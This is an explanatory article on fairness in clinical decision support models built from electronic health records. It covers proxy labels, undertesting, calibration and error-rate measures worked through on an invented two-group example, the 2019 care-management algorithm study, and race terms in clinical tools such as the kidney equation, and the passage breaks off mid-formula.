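# Fairness in clinical decision support built on electronic health records: choosing inputs, measures and validation evidence

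## How a risk score built from patient records makes different errors in different groups

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a patient, such as a risk score or an alert, to guide a decision. Much of this software now uses prediction models trained on electronic health records, the digital files in which hospitals and clinics document each patient's care. A model may estimate the chance that a patient on a ward will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), that a patient going home will return to hospital within 30 days, or that a person without symptoms will have a heart attack. The same model can miss more cases among women than among men, or raise more false alarms among Black patients than among White patients. The fairness debate concerns when such differences are wrong and what developers and hospitals should do about them.

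In a government survey, 71% of acute care hospitals in the United States had predictive models built into their record system in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). More than nine in ten of those hospitals used the models to predict risks for inpatients. Four in five got at least some of their models from their record system's supplier, so a flaw in one supplier's design can affect many wards at once.

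### From the record to the alert

The information in a patient's record depends on where the patient was treated. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) built models from three quite different sets of records. Those from an American intensive care unit contained demographic details, vital signs measured over time and admission notes. Those from a German transplant centre added laboratory results and patients' other illnesses. The ambulance sheets from a German emergency department included a pain score and a few lines on what had happened.

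Patient records are not a neutral measure of health. They cover only people who have access to care, as *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* points out, and most entries depend on a clinician's judgement. A blood result, for example, exists because someone thought the test worth ordering. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) traces bias to how staff collect and label data, to clinicians' unconscious attitudes and to the tools that later process the records.

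Developers start by choosing patients, and small mistakes at this stage matter. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared an automatic selection of pneumonia cases with a carefully checked set and found that errors on a minority of patients substantially changed the measured death rate. Stricter criteria helped, but they can introduce their own bias, which is hard to estimate. For example, a Hungarian cancer model included only patients with at least one laboratory measurement, a restriction that *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* lists among the study's limitations. If one group has fewer blood tests, a rule like this excludes more of its members.

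The harm from skewed selection depends on its cause. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied this for an ideal model, one that predicts the outcome as well as the inputs and group membership allow. If a patient's chance of being in the data depends only on the inputs, or only on the group, the ideal model's risk estimates still hold for the population outside the data. If that chance depends on the outcome as well as the inputs or the group, the estimates may be wrong for that population, and nobody can detect the error from the selected data without knowing how patients were selected.

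Some of a model's inputs, the variables it uses to make its prediction, measure contact with the health system more than illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all significant predictors. These have little to do with stroke but identify people who see doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see one. Inputs can also be missing. The emergency model of Roller and colleagues identified 86% of the most urgent patients overall, but 67% of those whose record gave no age. The same input can also mean different things in different patients. Kidney function estimated from creatinine is less reliable in frail patients with little muscle, which may be why the transplant model of Roller and colleagues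 did worse in older people.

The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and developers later test the model against it. Gaps in care can make this label wrong. Many sepsis models take their labels from laboratory definitions, so a patient whom nobody tested counts as a patient without sepsis. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes how, when clinicians test one group less than another at the same level of risk, that group's missed cases enter the data as healthy patients, and the model may learn to miss them too. Labels can also be wrong because they record a hurried judgement. When Roller and colleagues checked the urgency categories in their emergency records by hand, they found that about 30% were wrong.

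Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, usually on average over all patients. A small group contributes little to that average, so the model can fit its members poorly and still fit well overall. Group size does not fully explain these differences, however. In the intensive care data of Roller and colleagues, 71% of patients were White, 9% Black, 3% Hispanic and 2% Asian. The model predicted deaths significantly better for White patients than for Black patients, but its performance did not differ significantly between White patients and either Hispanic or Asian patients.

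The decision threshold is the predicted risk above which the software flags a patient. Statisticians want clinicians to set it by weighing harms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one that a patient with cancer needs. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. The balance of harms can vary with the patient, so a threshold that suits one group may not suit another.

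The final step is the response to the flag, which is automatic in some hospitals. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of a system in which the alert itself called the rapid response team, and which was associated with fewer inpatient deaths. More often, a clinician decides what to do, and may decide differently for different people. The best figures that Wang and colleagues offer on this come from a courtroom experiment. Judges who saw a risk estimate were less likely to jail affluent defendants (44.4%, against 59.5% without it) and more likely to jail poor ones (61.2%, against 45.8%). Doctors and nurses may or may not respond to risk estimates in the same way.

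Alerts also complicate any later test of the model. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explains that when staff successfully treat flagged patients, fewer of them have the outcome, so an accurate model appears to overestimate risk. If one group gets better treatment, this apparent error will be larger in that group.

### One model, two groups

An invented example illustrates the basic measures. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. The model gives each patient a predicted risk of either 35% (the high band) or 5% (the low band). The threshold for flagging a patient is 20%, so the software flags everyone in the high band and nobody in the low band.

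| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the outcome | 200 | 110 |
| **High band (flagged)** | 500 | 200 |
| with the outcome (true positives) | 175 | 70 |
| without it (false positives) | 325 | 130 |
| **Low band (not flagged)** | 500 | 800 |
| with the outcome (missed cases) | 25 | 40 |
| without it (true negatives) | 475 | 760 |
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 63.6% |
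| False positive rate | 40.6% | 14.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 35% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.75 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. It is 87.5% in A (175 of 200) and 63.6% in B (70 of 110). The model misses the other 12.5% in A and 36.4% in B, so a patient in B who will have the outcome is nearly three times as likely to go unflagged as one in A. The *false positive rate* is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. It is 40.6% in A (325 of 800) and 14.6% in B (130 of 890), so false alarms are far more common in A.

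*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and it is 35% in both groups (175 of 500 and 70 of 200). Van Calster and colleagues explain that sensitivity is calculated among patients who turned out to have the outcome, whereas positive predictive value is calculated among patients the model flagged. A nurse who answers the alerts would find them equally trustworthy in both groups and would have no way of noticing the 40 patients in B who got no alert.

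The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Group A has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. In 175 × 475 = 83,125 of them, the patient with the outcome is in the high band and the other is in the low band. In another 68,750, both patients are in the same band and so tie. The AUROC for group A is therefore (83,125 + 34,375) ÷ 160,000, or 0.73. The same calculation for group B gives 0.75. A hospital that compared only these figures would conclude that the model works slightly better in B, the group in which it misses more than a third of cases. Because the AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no patient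 would then reach the threshold.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated model that predicts a 20% risk, where about one in five such patients has the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 when researchers tested it on 894 new patients, yet 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. When a model is miscalibrated only for certain groups, care goes to the wrong people. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes risk scores that lead to too much screening of White patients and too little of Asian patients. The invented model is calibrated in both groups, where 35% of patients in the high band and 5% in the low band have the outcome, exactly as predicted.

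### Where the gap comes from

So a model can be perfectly calibrated in both groups, with equally reliable alerts, and still miss 12.5% of cases in group A and 36.4% in group B. This happens because risk is distributed differently in the two groups. Half of A is in the high band but only a fifth of B, so a larger share of B's cases occur among its many low-risk patients. If A had the same mix as B, with 200 patients in the high band and 800 in the low, its sensitivity would also drop to 63.6%.

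Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. They argue that when risk is distributed differently in two groups, a model that captures each person's risk accurately should be expected to have unequal error rates. Pfohl and colleagues reach much the same conclusion for the ideal model, so more data and better algorithms would not remove the gap. They found one exception, which requires that patients with the outcome look alike in both groups, that patients without it do too, and that only the proportions differ. A model that does not use group membership will then have equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates in the two groups. The invented groups do not meet that condition, and there is no reason to expect that real groups usually will.

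The table's numbers could arise because B is the healthier group, but they could also arise in other ways, so they don't show that the gap is harmless. Suppose clinicians test B less often, and 50 more patients in its low band had the outcome without anyone recording it. The model would still look perfectly calibrated on the recorded data, but its real sensitivity in B would be 70 of 160, or 44%.

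Or suppose the developers left out a blood test that would have split B's low band into 100 patients with a 26% risk and 700 with a 2% risk. The band would still contain 40 cases, so its average risk would still be 5%. But a model that included the test would flag those 100 patients, which would find 26 more cases but also raise 74 more false alarms. Sensitivity in B would rise to 87.3%, almost the same as in A. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with a bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income. Its risk estimates can be calibrated even though it refuses loans to people who would have repaid them. Calibration shows that a model's risk estimates are right on average for the patients it groups together, but not whether it should have grouped them.

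For this reason, Pfohl and colleagues want developers to state their assumptions about what causes a difference between groups before interpreting it. They also recommend comparing groups after matching them on inputs, outcome or predicted risk, as with the matched mix of bands above. They concede that a badly fitting model can still pass some of these comparisons.

Statistics alone will not settle which figures in the table should be equal. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, counted 63 fairness measures in the literature and found that the definition of fairness was still unclear. Most of the argument is between four views. Some researchers hold that other comparisons mean little unless the label is right. One care-management algorithm, for example, was roughly calibrated for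 health care costs but still understated how ill Black patients were. Others want race left out of the inputs, partly because they worry that "race-corrected" scores direct care away from minority patients. Still others want accurate risks in every group and decisions that do more good than harm in each (a balance that statisticians measure as net benefit), even if sensitivity then differs between groups. And some would require equalised odds, meaning the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, only a perfect model can meet that requirement and also have equal positive predictive values.

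## The view that fairness depends on the outcome a model is trained to predict

A model learns to reproduce its label, so if the label understates illness in one group, a model that fits it well will too. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithms in health care, and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan argue that anyone judging a model's fairness should check the label first. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for hospitals, insurers and regulators, calls an algorithm biased if people with the same score have different basic needs depending on their race or another sensitive attribute. This is a kind of calibration test, but it compares the score with the outcome that matters, which may differ from the recorded one.

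The argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that a record sometimes omits an illness but never invents one. Then, among patients with the same inputs:

chance of a recorded illness = chance of illness × chance that an ill patient gets a diagnosis

A model trained on recorded diagnoses estimates the probability that a patient will be diagnosed, which can differ from the probability that the patient is ill. Suppose 20% of patients are ill in each of two groups, but doctors diagnose 90% of the ill patients in the first group and only 50% in the second. A model that predicts the record perfectly will give the first group an average risk of 18% and the second 10%.

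Better inputs will not correct for unequal diagnosis, because they only improve the estimate of the chance that a patient has the disease multiplied by the chance that it is diagnosed if they do. Some inputs make the problem worse. If people who live far from a clinic are less likely to be diagnosed, a model that uses distance as an input will learn to predict that remote patients are healthier. Training on more records from the same clinics will reinforce this error.

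Sensitivity, the false positive rate, positive predictive value, calibration and AUROC fail as fairness measures for a related reason. They all require an auditor to know who had the outcome, and the auditor usually looks that up in the same record. Comparing the share of patients flagged in each group does not require knowing the outcome. This comparison may reveal a gap, but it cannot show whether the gap comes from a difference in health or in care.

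### The care-management algorithm

The best-known evidence concerns a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported on this algorithm, one of the most widely used, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Outsiders can rarely get detailed data on such a product, but these researchers had its inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict, its scores and data on the patients' later health.

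The data came from primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All had insurance, and their average age was about 51. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them.

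The label was a patient's total medical spending in the following year, used as a proxy for the need for care. An auditor who checked calibration for cost would have found little wrong, because Black and White patients with similar scores had similar spending. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

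The score did badly as a measure of illness, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c (a blood test that reflects sugar levels over recent months) 0.6 percentage points higher. Using results from earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap implied a 7.6% difference in mortality and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

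Both findings can be true because spending depends on the care people get as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific conditions constant. More of Black patients' spending went on emergency visits and dialysis, and less on surgery and specialists. These differences are not visible in the overall averages, where Black patients cost more, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illness.

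The study could not establish why spending was lower. Insured patients may still lack transport or time off work, and some may distrust doctors or receive worse treatment from them. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to a Black or a White doctor, took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many places in the programme would go to different patients if selection were based on illness. They compared a White patient just above the 97th percentile cutoff with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No model produced this figure, although people often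 quote it as the result of fixing the algorithm. The swaps used illness that the researchers could already see, whereas a real model has to predict it from the previous year's claims.

A second experiment comes closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict, and race was again not an input. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

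| Label used in training | Share of the top 3% who were Black | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients. But the new model captured almost as much of the avoidable cost as the old one (18.2% against 18.7%), which is the part a care programme might be able to reduce.

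Doctors did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is well within chance. Picking those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

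This is strong evidence that the label caused the problem, since changing the label alone removed most of it, and the national data make it unlikely that the problem was peculiar to one hospital. However, the experiments show who would have been selected, not whether anyone's health would have improved, and they compare only Black and White patients. In the wider literature, Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, also finds the evidence deepest on bias against Black patients and notes gaps for other groups. Researchers still use the case to test auditing methods, and one such paper, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, points out that an audit that only compared predictions with costs could not have detected the bias.

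Proxy labels remain common despite the manufacturer's experiment. In *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a review of 108 studies, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often measure health by spending or by how often people use services. After working with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in the 2021 playbook that a badly chosen label was a far more common cause of bias than unrepresentative training data. Obermeyer returned to the subject in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the American health policy research organisation KFF about the industry's progress since the 2019 study.

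### Other labels that stand in for the outcome that matters

Cost is one example of a recorded outcome, or *actual target*, that differs from what a tool ought to predict, its *ideal target*. The playbook lists other examples, and Obermeyer and colleagues rate all the tools below as having a high risk of bias.

| Use | Outcome that matters | What the tool predicts or measures | Why the two can differ by group |
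|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Planning a discharge | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | The same limitation affects people with little money more |
| Clinic scheduling | A choice not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some people face more barriers to attending |
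| Preventive care | A new disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |
| Grading knee X-rays | Severity of arthritis | Severity that a radiologist can see | Radiologists miss some causes of knee pain in underserved groups |

Unfair appointment scheduling can be blamed on a model's inputs or on the outcome it predicts. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes an algorithm whose schedules left Black patients waiting 33% longer than others. KFF attributes the gap to inputs that correlate with race, such as employment, postcode, insurance and past missed appointments. On Obermeyer's view, removing those inputs would leave the main fault, the choice of outcome, in place. A model trained to predict any missed appointment will still tend to flag people who have trouble getting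 to the clinic, based on whatever information remains. If the clinic then double-books their slots, they will wait longer when they do arrive. A label that recorded why people missed appointments would let the clinic offer some of them a lift instead.

### Illness that nobody diagnosed

Even when a label names the right disease, it can be wrong for some patients, because the record contains only diagnosed cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that this is a particular danger in low- and middle-income countries, where doctors often miss high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease, or record them only once they are advanced.

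The two invented groups show how this affects an audit. The model flags only the high band, and group B has 110 recorded cases. Suppose that 90 more people in B are ill but undiagnosed, and that all of them are in the low band.

| | Group A | Group B in the record | Group B in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 200 | 110 | 200 |
| Flagged (true positives) | 175 | 70 | 70 |
| Missed cases | 25 | 40 | 130 |
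| Risk in the low band | 5% | 5% | 16.25% |
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 63.6% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Both groups actually have 200 cases per 1,000 patients, but the model identifies 175 in A and only 70 in B. The low band in B contains 130 cases among 800 patients, a true risk of 16.25%. Doctors have diagnosed only 40 of those cases, so the recorded risk is 40/800, or 5%, which matches the model's prediction. An audit against the record therefore shows perfect calibration. It also shows that the model ranks patients slightly better in B than in A, although its true ranking performance in B is little better than chance.

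The gap in recorded sensitivity, 87.5% in A against 63.6% in B, might at least make an auditor suspicious, but it would shrink if care in B got worse. If doctors had diagnosed only 10 of the 130 cases in the low band, recorded sensitivity in B would be 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, the same as in A. The model would still be finding 35% of the real cases in B, and a hospital that judged fairness by equal sensitivity would have no reason to act.

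Correcting the label would not by itself flag any of these patients, since 16.25% is still below the 20% threshold, but it would let the model learn which of them are at risk. Suppose that all 90 undiagnosed patients are among the 400 people in the low band who see a doctor least often, and that the 40 diagnosed cases are split equally between those 400 and the other 400. Both halves then have a recorded risk of 5%, so visit frequency would not help a model trained on recorded diagnoses to separate them. Their true risks are 27.5% (110 of 400) and 5% (20 of 400), so a model trained on the true outcome could use visit frequency to identify and flag the first half. This would raise sensitivity in B from 35% to 90% and add 290 false alarms.

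### Tests, missing records and faulty devices

Selective testing is a special case of missed diagnosis. One organisation that worked with Obermeyer and colleagues wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. The usual method would train a model on all patients to predict a high HbA1c result. But many patients have no result, and this method would treat them as if their blood sugar were normal.

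The organisation trained its model only on patients who had taken the test, then used it to estimate risk for everyone. It planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest predicted risk. In early results, the model disproportionately selected patients of colour and people living in lower-income neighbourhoods. The method assumes that untested people resemble tested people with the same inputs. That may be false, because doctors order tests partly for reasons they don't record. The home tests will show whether the people with the highest predicted risk have high blood sugar, but not how many ill people the model wrongly ranked as low risk.

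Patients with little access to care may also leave gaps in a model's inputs. The German emergency model, for example, did worse when a patient's age was missing, though poor access is only one possible reason for that. An ambulance crew may also have no time to ask. The link with disadvantage is clearer in data from wearable devices and health apps. Zhao and colleagues report that older, rural and poorer people are less likely to take up these technologies and keep using them, so the patients who most need help are often missing from the training data. Gaps can also affect the label. If a model predicts return visits to one hospital, a patient who becomes ill again but cannot get there counts as a success.

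A device can also produce a complete but inaccurate record. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Zhao and colleagues cite systematic reviews that found oximeters may overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin, which makes dangerously low levels easier to miss. The problem drew particular attention during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many patients monitored their oxygen at home. Heart-rate sensors in wearable devices use similar optics and may also be less accurate on darker skin.

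The effect of a falsely high oxygen reading on a prediction model depends on whether the reading is an input or part of the label. As an input, it makes a patient look healthier, and an audit against a reliable outcome, such as death, could detect the error. The error is harder to detect when the reading is part of the label. Suppose that a model predicts which patients' oxygen will fall below 90%, and that the device reads three points too high in one group. A patient in that group whose true level is 88% has a reading of 91% and is recorded as not having the outcome. Testing the model against the same readings will repeat the error, but arterial blood samples, which measure oxygen directly, would reveal it.

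### How to choose a label

Obermeyer and colleagues advise hospitals to identify the decision the model will inform before they look at any data. People who run a tool often cannot say what it predicts. In one example from the playbook, the head of a population health team describes a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention, but the fact that it predicts cost appears only in the developer's promotional material. It is more useful to ask what the team does with the score. The team enrols people whose health is likely to get worse and who could benefit from extra help, so the ideal target is a need for care that the programme can meet.

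The next step is to make that ideal measurable. Health has no single measure, so Obermeyer and colleagues recommend using several. For care management, they used the number of active chronic conditions, then blood pressure, HbA1c, cholesterol, kidney function and red blood cell levels. If a score looks fair by one measure but unfair by five others, that one measure is probably flawed.

To compare the groups, the hospital then sorts patients by score into bands, such as tenths, and plots the average of the candidate outcome in each band, with a separate line for each group. If the lines coincide, people with the same score have the same need. If one line is higher, that group has to be more ill to get the same score. The hospital can also run a statistical test at the threshold it uses. It repeats the graph for each candidate outcome, retrains the model on the best outcome and draws the graph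 again with the new scores.

The decision also determines which errors matter most. Places in a care programme are scarce, and giving one to a patient who doesn't need it takes it from someone who does, so the playbook gives priority to calibration. In emergency triage, missed cases matter more than false alarms, because a quick first assessment takes few resources but leaving a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room may be fatal. One academic hospital worked with the researchers to check its triage system for missed cases. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes that it could find in the records. By that standard, the existing system was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

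American discrimination law contains a similar idea. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that a prison system discriminated against women by requiring guards to be above a minimum height and weight. The prison system was using body size as a substitute for strength, which the job needed and which it could have tested directly.

### When every available label has faults

The obvious objection is that hospitals use cost and diagnosis codes because they have them, while better outcomes are often missing from the record. The better outcomes that are recorded have the same weakness, though to a lesser degree. Chronic conditions count only if a doctor diagnosed them, and blood pressure readings exist only for people who came to an appointment. Obermeyer and colleagues concede this and claim only that their alternative measures are far less biased than cost.

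The concession means that the 2019 study probably understated the problem it found. If Black patients were also less likely to be diagnosed, the real gap in illness at a given score was larger than the measured gap of one condition. It also means that the retrained model still missed some people for the same reason as the old one. The retrained model was still an improvement, and hospitals have to choose among the labels available to them.

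Where no label in the record is good enough, the playbook advises buying or collecting better data, and suspending the model if that fails too. In the invented example, a hospital could examine 100 randomly chosen patients from the low band in group B instead of testing everyone. It would expect to find about 16 with the illness, compared with the 5 expected from the record. Those cases would be too few to train a new model, but they would show that the old one could not be trusted. The selection has to be random, because testing only the patients doctors are already worried about would reproduce the original bias. This remedy works for conditions that a test can confirm, but it is much less useful for outcomes such as pain, where the patient's own report may be the best evidence available.

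People also disagree about what a care management programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that predicting cost made some sense, since one purpose of these programmes is to save money. But they argue that the programmes mainly prevent the crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget should therefore, on their argument, predict avoidable cost. However, the sickest patients are not always those whom a programme can help most. Obermeyer and colleagues adopt the health systems' assumption that need and benefit go together, which they could not test with their data. If that assumption is wrong, the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy label, though a better one than cost.

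Choosing a correct label also doesn't settle whether a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable. In the original version of the invented example, every case is in the record, but the model still misses a larger share of cases in group B than in group A. Obermeyer and Mullainathan's position on race as an input follows from their view of labels. The care-management algorithm was biased even though it did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues write that if a model predicts the right outcome, developers may want to include race because it can make the predictions more accurate.

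## The view that race should not be an input

Other researchers think that a gain in accuracy does not by itself justify putting race into a formula. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, listed 13 clinical tools that changed a patient's result according to race, and asked what justified each adjustment. Some developers had offered no explanation, and others had offered one that led back to outdated racial science or biased data. The table lists five of the tools.

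| What the tool estimates | What the race term did | What the critics feared |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital from heart failure | Added 3 points for patients who were not Black | Less specialist care for Black patients |
| Risk of dying in heart surgery | Raised a low-risk patient's estimate from 0.492% to 0.586% if the patient was Black | Surgeons steering Black patients away from operations |
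| Chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean | Lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women | More repeat caesareans |
| Chance that pain in the side comes from a kidney stone | Added 3 points, out of a possible 13, for patients who were not Black | Less thorough investigation of Black patients |
| Ten-year risk of a fracture | Multiplied a woman's risk by 0.43 if she was Black, 0.50 if Asian and 0.53 if Hispanic | Later treatment for weak bones |

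The race terms raise Black patients' scores in some tools and lower them in others. A Black patient with heart failure could miss out on a specialist's attention because of a low score, while a high score could lead to a Black surgical patient being denied the operation. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from such tools.

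### Why a correlation is not enough

The developers looked for patient characteristics that correlated with the outcome, found that race was one, and kept it in the formula. Vyas and colleagues accept that this method was defensible but object to keeping race. They argue that whether race belongs in the formula should depend on why it correlates with the outcome, which the developers mostly did not know.

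Vyas and colleagues concede that a race term might be justified if differences between racial groups had a genetic cause. They think a genetic cause is very unlikely, because people differ genetically more within racial groups than between them. In their view, the differences in large datasets more often reflect the effects of racism on health, such as prolonged stress. Morse, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Special Issue Guest Editorial*, use the term "racial biological essentialism" for the opposing belief that races are distinct populations with their own inherited characteristics.

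A race term can then carry past inequality into future care. Suppose that Black women have had fewer successful vaginal births after a caesarean partly because of the care they received. The formula predicts a lower chance of success for the next Black woman, so her doctor is less inclined to offer a vaginal birth, and she has another caesarean. The study behind this calculator also found that marital status and insurance type correlated with success, but the developers left both out of the formula. They presumably saw that being unmarried does not itself make a birth harder, and the critics want them to apply the same scrutiny to race.

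The third complaint is that a race term applies a group average to a person, using categories that fit many people badly. Vyas and colleagues ask whether a pregnant woman from the Dominican Republic who identifies as both Black and Hispanic should get both deductions, and whether a patient with a white mother and a Black father should get a kidney adjustment. The guidelines gave no answer. Taken alone, this complaint would rule out every input, since even age assigns a 60-year-old the average risk of 60-year-olds. The complaint is stronger when nobody can say what the category measures, so *Bias in medical AI* urges researchers to specify as precisely as possible the social or biological cause that race stands in for.

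Vyas and colleagues want anyone developing or using such a tool to ask whether robust evidence supports the race adjustment, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains it, and whether it would relieve or worsen health inequities. They do not propose a complete ban, but while the cause remains uncertain, they favour the practice that may reduce inequity. This preference rests on a judgement about which mistakes are worse, which someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to accept.

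They give less evidence that race terms caused harm than that the terms were poorly justified. They inferred harm from each score's purpose and did not measure whether a race term changed how clinicians treated anyone. They cite a study of a Boston hospital in which Black and Latino patients with heart failure were less likely than White patients to be admitted to the cardiology ward, but the study does not show that a score was responsible. They also cite the care-management algorithm, which supports their concern about past inequality but had no race term. Their clearest case against a race term is the kidney stone score. Its developers never suggested why Black patients would have fewer stones, and race did not predict stones when other researchers tested the score on new patients.

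### How the kidney equation used race

The kidney equations are a harder case because their race term reflected a real average difference. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how much blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring it directly means infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, so laboratories normally estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. But the level of creatinine in the blood also depends on how much the body produces. On average, Black Americans have more creatinine in their blood than other Americans with the same measured GFR.

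A research consortium, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), published the equation that became standard in 2009. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dl, it is:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black

Without the factor for race, the equation gives a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.68 mg/dl a result of 18.0. If his record describes him as Black, the laboratory multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 20.9. In the United States, a patient starts to gain time on the kidney transplant list when the estimate falls to 20 or below, so the same blood sample qualifies him only if he is not recorded as Black. Under this equation, a Black man of 50 would reach the cut-off at a creatinine of about 3.81, and any other man of 50 at about 3.37, so the Black man had to wait until his creatinine rose further.

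*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes the adjustment as artificially raising Black patients' estimated kidney function and delaying their diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. The delay follows from the arithmetic, but whether the increase is artificial is open to dispute. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, studied 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease whose GFR researchers had measured directly. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had a measured GFR 12.8% higher than the others. The cause of this difference was unknown. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, but Vyas and colleagues regard that explanation as doubtful.

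### The 2021 equation

There are two ways to take race out of such an equation. A laboratory can stop applying the 1.159 factor, which gives every patient the result that the old equation gave to people who were not Black. Or developers can go back to the original data and fit a new equation without race. CKD-EPI did the second in 2021. For a man with creatinine above 0.9, the new equation, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* sets out in full, is:

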